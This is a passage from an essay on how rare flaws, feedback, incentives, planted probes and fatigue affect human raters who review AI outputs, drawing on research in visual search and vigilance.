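Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, a widening of the category that the researchers named prevalence-induced concept change.

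The change was difficult to prevent. It occurred even when the researchers told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common, asked them to judge the same colour the same way throughout, or promised $10 to each of the five most consistent students. The money made the change smaller by the researchers' statistical measure, but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students' idea of blue narrowed.

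Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that feedback explains why people become stricter in one experiment and more lenient in another. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, they had people judge whether dots were blue, both with feedback after each dot and without any, as the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Once blue dots were rare, the 51 people whose results they analysed answered "blue" less often with feedback and more often without it. An experiment with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded gave similar results.

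Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of different things with and without feedback. Without it, they know only how often they have given each answer. When targets become rare, they notice they keep answering "no", suspect they have become too strict about what counts as a target, and start to say "yes" to doubtful items. With feedback, they can see their mistakes. Since most items are now non-targets, more of those mistakes are false alarms, and people respond by saying "yes" less often.

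The order of the two conditions also mattered. In the shape experiment, people who had just worked with feedback and rare targets stayed cautious when the feedback stopped, and their category didn't widen. Raters may likewise carry habits from training into the work that follows. Showing people examples of the category did not change the direction of the shift, so a page of reference examples may not keep raters' standards fixed.

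Most of this evidence concerns single items, but *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports a similar contrast in visual search. People looked for a letter T among Ls, with a target present in either 80% or 20% of displays. At the lower prevalence, the 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner. The 98 who received no feedback didn't miss more targets or give up sooner, but they raised more false alarms.

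The meta-analysis, which Cox co-wrote, doesn't suggest that this happens in every search without feedback. If feedback adds about 0.97 to the shift and the overall average is 1.80, the average without feedback must be at least about 0.8, which is still a shift toward caution. Removing feedback therefore makes searchers less cautious, but may not make them stricter than they were to begin with.

If raters start to count more borderline answers as flawed, the reported flaw rate can hide a model's progress. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a clear flaw and another 20% are borderline, such as answers that are slightly too confident. Raters flag all the clear flaws and a quarter of the borderline answers, or 25% of the total. The next model has clear flaws in only 5% of its answers, and 20% are still borderline. If raters now flag three-quarters of the borderline answers, they flag 20%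 of the total. The reported rate has fallen only from 25% to 20%, although three-quarters of the clear flaws have gone. Periodically giving raters the same set of borderline answers, without telling them which ones are repeats, would reveal this drift.

### Is missing rare flaws a mistake?

When flaws are rare, it is sensible for raters to require more evidence before flagging one. Similarly, a doctor in London, where malaria is rarer, should need better evidence to diagnose it in a patient with a fever than a doctor in Lagos. The threshold for raters is β*, the likelihood ratio at which flagging becomes worthwhile.

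Let x be the evidence that an answer is flawed, measured from the point where the two curves cross. The curve for flawed answers then has its mean at d′/2, and the curve for sound answers has its mean at −d′/2. Dividing the height of one curve by that of the other shows that evidence of strength x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a flawed answer as from a sound one. Setting this ratio equal to β* and taking logarithms gives the best criterion. If p is the share of answers that are flawed and only mistakes carry a cost, it is

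c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

The table applies the formula to a rater with a d′ of 2. The 2% row is the earlier stream of 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers flawed | Best c, equal costs | Flaws found | Best c, miss costs 49 times as much | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | −1.95 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | −0.85 | 97% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 17% | 0 | 84% |
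| 0.1% | 3.45 | 0.7% | 1.51 | 31% |

By this standard, the people in the 2005 experiment may not have been cautious enough. If their false-alarm rate at 50% prevalence was 7%, like their miss rate, their d′ was about 2.95. To make the fewest mistakes at 1% prevalence, they would have needed a c of about 1.56 and would have missed 53% of the targets, not 30%. This comparison is rough because the false-alarm rate is an assumption, but it fits a wider pattern. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018), a review of how perceptual decisions fall short of the ideal, discusses criteria that people place badly or fail to adjust properly.

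A rater who misses rare flaws may be doing what is best for someone who considers false alarms and missed flaws equally bad. Developers usually consider missed flaws worse. A false alarm may take a few minutes of a second reader's time, but if a flaw is missed, the model can learn to repeat it, or it can reach a user who relies on the answer.

The formula also shows that skill is especially valuable when flaws are rare. At 2% prevalence, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, raising d′ from 2 to 3 lowers the best c from 1.95 to 1.30 and increases the share of flaws found from 17% to 58%. At 50% prevalence, the same gain in skill increases the share only from 84% to 93%.

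### What scores and pay teach raters

Raters learn how serious each kind of mistake is from how the organiser scores and pays them. A programme that ranks raters by overall accuracy treats missing a flaw and raising a false alarm as equally bad, regardless of its instructions about safety. Ranking them by agreement with their colleagues creates much the same problem, because when nearly all answers are sound, passing an answer is the surest way to agree.

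Suppose a rater judges 1,000 answers, 20 of which are flawed, and the organiser knows which ones. The organiser could pay one cent for every correct judgment, or one cent for every sound answer passed and 49 cents for every flawed answer caught.

| Rater | One cent per correct judgment | 49 cents per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | $9.80 | $9.80 |
| Flags everything | $0.20 | $9.80 |
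| d′ = 2, c = 1.95 | $9.82 | $11.47 |
| d′ = 2, c = 0 | $8.41 | $16.49 |

Under the first scheme, a careful rater using the best possible criterion earns two cents more than one who passes everything unread. A rater who finds 84% of the flaws earns less than either. Under the second scheme, that rater earns the most, and neither blanket strategy does well. In practice, an organiser can pay such a bonus only on known-answer items, because the right verdict on the others is unknown.

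Paying raters for each item, whether or not they judge it correctly, also encourages them to stop checking early. If a proper check takes five minutes and one answer in 50 is flawed, a rater spends more than four hours checking per flawed answer. A rater who skips the checks finishes many times faster and is seldom wrong. Hourly pay removes that incentive but doesn't reward finding flaws.

There is evidence that rewards can change how people search. Kunar and colleagues cite work by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which the low-prevalence effect shrank when people earned rewards for correct answers and lost them for missed targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), Hadjipanayi and colleagues also reduced the effect by attaching high financial rewards to the rarer targets. These were visual tasks, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the targets being visual.

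Explaining the stakes can also help. When Kunar and colleagues emphasised the medical importance of searching mammograms for cancer in one experiment, people without medical training missed fewer cancers. Signing a pledge to do their best reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets in a search for letters but not in mammograms, possibly because looking for cancer already felt important. Raters who sort through dull material might benefit from knowing what a missed flaw could lead to, and telling them takes little effort.

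Kunar and colleagues also tested false feedback. Sixty people searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a tumour. After each block, one group saw a message saying that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, regardless of their real performance. This group missed fewer cancers than people who received no message, but they also raised more false alarms, and their d′ did not reliably change. Telling another group that they were doing slightly better than average had no detectable effect. In a second experiment, false messages about both kinds of error led to more false alarms without reducing misses.

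The false message therefore moved the criterion, and an honest statement of the consequences of errors might do the same. The honest statement is also likely to work for longer. Lyu and colleagues point out that information people know to be unreliable is unlikely to keep its effect, and raters who compare notes would soon discover that they had all been told they were doing badly.

### Remedies that failed

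Researchers have tried many ways to make people search more thoroughly, and most have failed. Becker and colleagues describe several of them:

- Making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate the effect.
- An eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. They searched no more thoroughly, and the effect was as large as before.
- Video recording improved detection overall, but people still missed more targets when targets were rare.

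Splitting the search into smaller parts didn't help people find rare targets either. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, divided the items into two sets separated in space or time. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. People found more of the rare targets only when they were given bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

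One change to the question removed the low-prevalence effect. Taylor and colleagues asked people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. But this produces a candidate in every display, even though the great majority of displays contain no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people said whether their candidate was a target, and the effect returned at that step.

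The failed fixes, such as a delay or an eye tracker, may give people the chance to look more carefully, but they don't change people's belief that there is probably nothing to find, or make finding something more worthwhile. The equivalents for raters would be a minimum time on each answer, a display of unread passages, or a long report split in half. It would be unwise to spend much on any of these without a trial.

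Two of the ideas may have better versions for text. An organiser can require a step that is hard to complete without checking, such as copying out the source sentence that supports the main claim, instead of making raters wait. Raters could also mark the most doubtful sentence in every answer before giving a verdict. Their verdicts might still be too lenient, but a specialist could check the marked sentences much faster than whole answers. Neither version appears in the experiments above, so both need testing.

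### How far the effect reaches beyond searching pictures

The low-prevalence effect also appears when people compare images instead of searching them. Caruso and colleagues describe a study by Papesh and colleagues in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. Mismatches were harder to catch when they were rare, but only if people received feedback on their accuracy. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues report that fingerprint examiners studied by Growns and Kukucka showed a clear low-prevalence effect when they received feedback, but their judgments did not shift in either direction without it.

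Two more of the studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss follow this pattern. People watching for road hazards, and both novices and experts looking for cancerous blood cells, became more cautious at low prevalence only when they got feedback. Removing the feedback did not reliably make them stricter, though. All of these tasks, whether they involve faces, fingerprints, roads or cells, are still visual, and the evidence needed for a decision is in front of the person making it.

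The closest evidence on judgments of text comes from the last of Levari and colleagues' experiments. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific studies without receiving feedback. Other people had rated the proposals from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became less common for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. Participants who saw no change in how common unethical proposals were judged the ambiguous ones as before.

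This is one experiment, and ethical acceptability can't be checked against a correct answer the way a claim about a test log can. The result may therefore apply better to some of a rater's judgments than to others. But it does show that prevalence can affect decisions about written material, and that the shift may be towards flagging more.

Experiments with constant feedback probably exaggerate how cautious raters will become, because raters get so little feedback in practice. Caruso and colleagues make the same point about working radiologists and screeners. The effect on raters probably depends on the kind of flaw. Some flaws, such as an overconfident answer or a weak warning, are matters of degree, and raters without feedback may come to object to smaller and smaller ones. Whether an agent ran the tests it reports is usually clear-cut once the rater opens the log, and the danger there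 is that the rater stops opening it.

An organiser can test both predictions with one experiment. Two groups of raters judge the same test answers, some borderline and some with a flaw that only a check would reveal. For one group, half of the surrounding answers are flawed, and for the other only 2% are. Neither group receives feedback. If rarity widens raters' idea of a flaw, the second group will flag more of the borderline answers. If rarity makes raters stop checking early, the second group will open fewer logs and sources. The organiser should look at each rater's decisions separately, because when rarity biases all the raters in the same direction, a majority vote won't correct the error.

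## Placing known flaws in everyday work

Raters who expect an answer to be sound are usually right, so it is hard to persuade them to expect flaws. An organiser can instead make them see flaws more often by mixing probes, which are items with a known flaw, into their ordinary work. The model's own error rate stays the same, and raters can also find out which of the known flaws they missed. Airports have used this method for decades.

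### Threat Image Projection

Baggage screeners look at X-ray images of bags that almost never contain a weapon. With Threat Image Projection (TIP), software occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag learns immediately that the threat was artificial, and the system records which of these threats each screener catches.

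The US Federal Aviation Administration took up Threat Image Projection (TIP) in the 1990s, after Congress directed it to improve the human side of airport security. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, gave two reasons to expect TIP to work. People retain a skill longer when they spread out their practice, and practice carries over better when it resembles the job.

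Airports now use TIP to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback that real work seldom provides, and measure their performance (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

There is little public evidence that TIP helps screeners find real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also said TIP made the work more engaging. But the two sets of airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check. Laboratory experiments provide better evidence about the general method.

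### Bursts of frequent targets

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe how Wolfe and colleagues tested bursts of frequent targets in 2007. People practised on 300 X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of these images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among them. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and people received feedback during the bursts.

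People no longer missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. But they raised more false alarms and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had lowered their criterion without making them better at recognising weapons. Two later studies, one on cervical cancer screening and one with baggage screeners, found that bursts both lowered the criterion and raised d′. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve d′ only in tasks where rarity had reduced it.

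Bursts add a lot of work, since these added 400 images to a stream of 1,000, and their effect wears off within a few dozen items. Chen and Howe therefore kept targets frequent throughout. They added images that all contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%, and told people about the added images and the reason for them. To offset the extra work, one person instead of two did the first reading of each image.

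With probes, people became more willing to report a target. In the first experiment, they also searched longer before answering that there was none, averaging 23 seconds compared with 14 under the two-reader system. But neither experiment provided convincing evidence that d′ was higher than with two readers, so an organiser who already has two people read every answer has little reason to replace one of them with probes.

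### Probes scattered through the work

Becker and colleagues compared scattering probes one at a time through the work with presenting them in a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each student searched 250 ordinary displays without feedback, 10% of which contained a T. They also searched a similar set with 50 extra displays. For one group, the extra displays were scattered through the set, and all contained a T. For the other, they came in a single burst, and half contained a T. After each extra display, students learned whether it had contained a T and, if so, saw the T circled.

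Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when they were also given extra Ts, and neither method was detectably better. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. Scattered probes have the practical advantage of letting an organiser follow a person's performance through the day.

The second experiment tested whether probes help people find targets that the probes don't contain. People looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the 150 ordinary displays, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained it. In the table, d is the average change in people's hit rates divided by the standard deviation of those changes.

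| Share of probes with this target | Change in hit rate on ordinary displays (d) |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

A target that never appeared in the probes gained nothing. Its small decline could easily be due to chance.

The third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 people as they searched larger displays. One target appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. People found 75.6% of the ordinary targets when there were probes and 68.0% when there were none. With probes, they tended to look first at letters that resembled the frequently probed target, such as Ls before Qs if that target was T. They didn't examine more letters before answering that there was no target. They never looked at the target in 12.5% of the displays that had one, compared with 17.8% without probes.

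Becker and colleagues conclude from the steady false-alarm rate that people became better at finding targets, not just readier to report them. But false alarms were too rare for the researchers to calculate d′, and a small rise would have been hard to see. If the false-alarm rate was 1% without probes, a greater readiness to report targets could by itself have raised hits from 68.0% to 75.6% while raising false alarms only to 1.8%, or about one more per person. The eye movements are better evidence that people improved, because they looked at the target more often. AI answers without flaws probably contain more suspicious-looking material than a display of letters, so probes would probably increase raters' false alarms somewhat.

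### Why feedback helps here

In the fourth experiment, 81 people searched for the same two targets, and about half received no feedback on the probes. Without feedback, the probes looked like any other display, so people could learn from them only that targets were fairly common. Across both groups, the hit rate rose from 68.7% without probes to 74.4% with them, and the rise wasn't reliably larger with feedback. Encountering targets more often therefore seems to matter more than feedback.

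People who received feedback found more targets overall (75.1% compared with 68.0%), which Becker and colleagues interpret as a benefit of feedback. However, the feedback group's advantage was similar in the displays without probes, where nobody received feedback. Some people in that group may have carried the benefit over from an earlier block, or the groups may have differed from the start.

There is still a good reason to tell raters about the probes they miss. A rater who misses a probe and never finds out thinks it was another sound answer. People without feedback missed about 30% of the probes, and the ones they missed couldn't have made targets seem more common to them.

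In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, by contrast, feedback after every item made people more cautious about reporting rare targets. The two findings are compatible because feedback on every item mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, whereas every probe contains a target. Caruso and colleagues similarly attribute the success of bursts to people using the items with feedback to estimate how common targets were, and keeping that expectation afterwards.

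Organisers can give immediate feedback only on items whose answers they already know, so the mix of those items matters. A field experiment on a labelling platform tested balanced feedback.

### False feedback, appeals and rewards

Telling raters that they are missing flaws would take less work than planting flaws. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (Schwark and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea. When people correctly judged that a display had no target, they were told 20% of the time that they had missed one. They then found more of the real targets but raised more false alarms. They also won and lost points for their answers, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

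This would do more harm than good in rating AI outputs. Suppose a rater correctly passes 941 sound answers and misses 8 flawed ones. If the organiser reported a fifth of the correct passes as misses, the rater would receive about 188 false reports and 8 true ones. After rereading those answers, the rater might stop trusting the feedback or begin to see flaws that aren't there. A model trained on the rater's judgments would then learn to avoid good answers.

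Deceiving people about their performance in a job they depend on is also wrong, and it may discourage them. In the mammogram experiment by Kunar and colleagues, people falsely told that they were doing badly rated their own effort at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 for people who received no message and 4.5 for people told that they were doing well.

Honest appeals avoid these problems. In the same experiments, stressing the importance of finding cancer lowered people's criterion without a detectable rise in false alarms. In the letter search, the signed pledge instead raised d′ and had no clear effect on the criterion. Each comparison involved only 40 people, so these differences may not replicate.

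Rewards are also less dependable than the successful studies suggest. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* mentions contradictory findings by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist. In its own experiments, prevalence affected people more than reward did. Rewards still work well with probes, because probes supply the known flaws that a bonus scheme needs.

### How many probes to add

Let N be the number of ordinary answers, p the share of them that are flawed, and q the share of flawed items that raters should experience. The number of probes to add is

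k = N(q − p) / (1 − q)

If 2% of 1,000 answers are flawed, adding 50 probes produces 70 flawed items out of 1,050, or 6.7%. Reaching 20% takes 225 probes, because each probe also adds to the total.

The next table shows the estimated effect on the ordinary answers. The estimates are for a rater with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad and sets the best criterion for the prevalence they experience.

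| Probes added | Prevalence experienced | c | Ordinary flaws found (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.95 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 | 6.7% | 1.32 | 7 | 10 |
| 89 | 10% | 1.10 | 9 | 18 |
| 225 | 20% | 0.69 | 12 | 44 |
| 960 | 50% | 0 | 17 | 156 |

Real raters will probably change less than this. In the third and fourth experiments by Becker and colleagues, probes raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, but the hit rate rose by only six to eight percentage points.

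Probes also take time. At two minutes per item, 1,000 answers take about 33 hours; 50 probes add an hour and 40 minutes, and 225 add seven and a half hours. Explaining the stakes to raters may achieve part of the effect in less time. By the same formula, a rater for whom 2% of items are flawed, but who considers a miss about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, should use the same criterion as a rater for whom 20% are flawed and who considers the two errors equally bad. It seems sensible to explain the stakes first, start with about 50 probes, and add more only if raters still miss too many flaws.

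Some of the added items should be sound, so that they measure false alarms as well as hits. Otherwise, a rater who suspected that an item was a test would know it was flawed. But if half of the added items are sound, reaching 20% takes 600 of them instead of 225, which means 20 hours of extra work. One sound item for every five flawed ones is a reasonable compromise and takes 284 added items. Second readers who check the raters' flags on ordinary answers will find more false alarms with no extra work.

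### Choosing and scheduling the probes

Becker's second experiment suggests that probes should cover every type of flaw that matters, but there may be too many types. Suppose there are 20, and each appears once in 1,000 ordinary answers. If the organiser adds 50 probes to those answers and spreads them evenly across the types, each type will make up only about 0.3% of what raters see. Concentrating the probes on the five most harmful types would raise each of those to about 1%.

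Probes may also help people find related targets. According to Chen and Howe, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people were better at finding a rare tool when another tool appeared often. A water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Nobody knows how similar two flaws in text must be for practice with one to help raters find the other. Practice with false claims about tests may or may not help them notice a false claim about which files an agent changed. Until someone tests this, it is safer to include several versions of each important flaw and to change the less important types every few weeks.

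The research is less clear about how quickly people's expectations change. CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from a British security research centre, describes expectations as building up slowly and depending more on long experience than on the last few items. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst fades quickly. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that feedback on one block of images affected how many lesions people missed in the next. A steady supply of probes makes sense whichever account is right. If the organiser added 50 probes to every 1,000 answers, someone who judges about 210 items a day would see ten of them. The probes should come at irregular intervals, which makes them harder to predict and which Cormier and Fobes expected to work better than a fixed schedule.

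Raters should know that the organiser plants flaws in the outputs they review. Chen and Howe gave people a full explanation because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and people still became more willing to report a target. The US Transportation Security Administration describes its tests on a public web page called *Threat Image Projection*. An organiser can explain why it plants flaws and roughly how common they are, pay raters for the time they spend on them, and identify each one after the rater has judged it.

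### Using probe results to assess raters

An organiser should be careful about judging individual raters by their results on probes. A rater who catches 30 of 50 probes has a hit rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends combining enough data for a sound statistical analysis, using a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find, and allowing for how hard each image is. For raters, the last point means comparing people only on probes of similar difficulty.

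The results also have to reach whoever plans the training. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that airports had failed to send complete TIP results to the national database, which limited their use in improving training. Incompatible software was one cause. A developer that hires raters through several contractors could easily have the same problem.

### Probes that raters recognise

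If raters can recognise a probe, they may catch it without noticing the flaw. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate how realistic 600 TIP images looked. After a correction for the extra missed images in the sample, 34% appeared unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed a gun where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The unrealistic share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for threats inside a bag, where clutter makes odd placements less obvious.

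Screeners at this airport caught 88% of TIP threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They also warn that screeners might start to look for signs of TIP instead of weapons. TIP still seems useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on it also do better on a certification test.

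Raters could also recognise probes in text. If they recognise 40% of probes as planted and catch 60% of the rest, their measured hit rate will be 76%, although they catch only 60% of flaws that don't look planted. A probe might stand out because another model wrote the altered sentence, because its log has the wrong date, or because it contains a mistake that current models no longer make. Including natural flaws, and making harmless edits to items without flaws, reduces this risk.

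Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest preparing complete images of bags with threats, so that someone can check them before use. This is difficult at a checkpoint where screeners can see the actual bag. Raters see only what the organiser sends them, so the organiser can have an expert check each probe together with its prompt, sources and logs. People outside the programme could then try to distinguish probes from natural flaws. If they are right much more than half the time, the probes need more work. Each rater should see a probe only once, and the organiser should retire it if raters begin to discuss it.

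### Flaws that the probes leave out

Good probes may still draw attention away from other flaws. In the eye-tracking experiment, people looked first at whatever resembled the frequent probes. That is useful if the probes match the flaws that matter most, but a new model may make mistakes that nobody thought to include in the probes. A rater who has seen dozens of altered numbers might check every number in a report and overlook a missing condition.

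Raters can score well on the usual probes and still overlook flaws of other types. Experts can find these misses by checking answers that raters have passed, but this is slow. If a rater misses 8 flaws and passes 941 sound answers, an expert would have to read about 120 passed answers to find one missed flaw. It is quicker to plant a few flaws of types that the probes don't normally include, perhaps five per rater each month, and give no feedback on them. These are too few to change what raters expect, but the combined results from many raters will show whether they are overlooking such flaws. When experts discover a new type of mistake in the model's real outputs, they should add it to the regular probes.

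### Keeping probes out of the training data

Raters' judgments on probes must stay out of the model's training data. With 225 probes and 20 natural flaws, raters who miss both at the same rate will approve about 11 flawed probes for every flawed answer the model wrote itself. If those judgments reach the reward model, the programme will reward many more mistakes than it would without probes. Even correctly flagged probes would distort the developer's figures by making the model's error rate look like 20% instead of 2%.

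The organiser should therefore keep a list, hidden from raters, of all known-answer items, and remove those items before sending the judgments to anyone who trains or evaluates the model. Searching the exported data for the text of each item will catch any that remain. The search should include raters' comments, because raters often quote the sentence they object to.

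## Planning sessions around fatigue

Timestamps on raters' probe judgments can show whether they catch fewer flaws late in a session than early on. Psychologists call this decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement, and because of it many airports and laboratories limit how long staff may search without a break. But the best-known evidence comes from tasks unlike reading AI outputs, and the results of the largest studies of people at work have been different.

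### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for signs of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple simulation of the job.

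Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a vigilance test that Mackworth published in 1948. A pointer moved round a blank white face, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, which people had to report. The review *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later studies of other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

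People who rested for half an hour after the first 30 minutes of the watch recovered completely. Others received a phone call an hour into the watch urging them to try harder, and their performance also rose sharply. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute this to the interruption, since they report that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Telling people how they were doing also reduced or removed the decline.

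### Why detection might fall

Resource theory holds that attention draws on a limited supply, which runs down with use. According to underload theory, monotony leaves people under-stimulated, so their minds wander. In a third account, people start a watch expecting more targets than there are, learn that targets are rare, and become less willing to report one. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supported this third account.

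Another explanation, which Rubinstein proposed in 2020 specifically for inspection work, is that people protect their energy by working faster and reporting fewer targets, perhaps without realising it. The table applies each idea to raters.

| Cause | What the rater does late in a session | When it should be worst |
|---|---|---|
| Attention runs down | Confuses flawed and sound answers more often | Answers are hard or come quickly |
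| The mind wanders | Passes some answers without taking them in | Work is slow and repetitive |
| The criterion rises | Reads as well as before but flags less | Flaws are rarer than the rater expected |
| The rater saves effort | Works faster, checks less and flags less | The workload is heavy |

Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to cover every case, and several causes could affect the same rater at once.

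### Sensitivity or criterion

Early reviews mostly found that the criterion rose during a watch while d′ held steady. In 1995, See and colleagues analyzed 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and reached a different conclusion. Klein and Feltmate report that d′ fell in the great majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71.

Most of those tasks involved fast streams of simple sights and sounds. Only four conditions combined a slow pace with letters, digits or other symbols, the closest match to rating text. In one, people could see everything they needed for the judgment, and d′ didn't fall. In the other three, they had to compare each item with a standard held in memory, and the average effect was 0.78. This might be a reason to keep the source and the guidelines open beside the answer, but four conditions are very little evidence.

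Researchers also dispute whether the measured falls in d′ are real. *Beyond detection rate* explains that when people raise few false alarms, as they do in these experiments, a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 3 judges 50 sound answers early in a session and 50 late, while the criterion, c, rises from 1 to 1.5. The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%. The false-alarm rate falls too, but the data won't show it because the rater will probably raise no false alarms in either period. The calculated d′ therefore drops by 0.5, although the rater can still tell flawed answers from sound ones just as well.

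Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, the stream included decoys, such as animals without four legs. d′ seemed to fall when the researchers calculated it from all the words, but it held steady and the criterion rose when they used only the targets and decoys. Fraulini and colleagues dispute the wider argument, and Klein and Feltmate think that rejecting falls in sensitivity altogether goes too far.

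For raters, it probably matters more whether a flaw stays in view. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, point out that no signal in the studies See and colleagues combined lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, so anyone who looked away at that moment missed it. A rater whose attention slips halfway through a report can reread the paragraph. Klein and Feltmate note that the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view. Someone who watches an AI agent work live, and must stop it before it deletes the wrong file, is much more like Mackworth's observers.

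### Baggage screeners

European rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested longer sessions for four months at an international airport. They randomly assigned some screeners to sessions of up to an hour, which the screeners could end early if they felt tired, and others to the usual 20 minutes. The 22 screeners with longer sessions averaged 35 minutes per session and caught 85.5% of the artificial threats inserted into the images, compared with 85.7% for the 19 screeners with 20-minute sessions.

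During the longer sessions, the hit rate fell only when screeners were viewing many images per minute. At every pace, they gradually worked faster and sent slightly fewer bags for hand searches. Rubinstein's theory predicts this pattern. If boredom were the main cause, the hit rate should have fallen most when screeners had little to do.

Buser and colleagues describe a similar result from another airport, where Meuter and Lacherez studied sessions of up to 30 minutes. Screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of artificial threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The hit rate stayed stable at a slower pace. Raters take far longer over each item, so that threshold doesn't apply to them. The equivalent for raters is probably a deadline too short for a proper check.

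### The breast-screening trial

In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually in the same order, so the last mammograms in a batch may be read by two tired people. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reversing the order for one reader would help. The trial covered about 1.2 million women and 360 readers at 46 centres, and a computer randomly chose the order for each batch.

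Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. Given the size of the trial, working in opposite orders is unlikely to increase the number of cancers found by more than about 5%.

The idea seems to have failed because readers weren't missing more cancers late in the batch. Readers detected cancer in nearly the same share of women from the first to the fortieth, but the share they wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

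A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to set in, but many readers went straight on to the next one. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's records to follow readers through up to 200 women's cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes even fast readers over an hour. It also counted missed cancers that came to light within three years. The share of cancers that readers caught didn't fall as they went on. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

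Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the readers raised their criterion for recalling women and searched for less time. This may have done little harm because they were at first recalling even women with slight signs of cancer, most of whom were healthy. A rater who starts with a high criterion makes fewer doubtful flags, so the same shift could make them miss more real flaws.

A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, which the 2024 paper summarises, did find a decline in detection. Over the first 100 women, the number of cancers found fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or about 5%. False alarms also fell, by 10 per 1,000, or 19%, so the radiologists avoided about 50 false alarms for each cancer they no longer caught. The study was observational, so the women whose images were read later may have differed from those whose images were read earlier.

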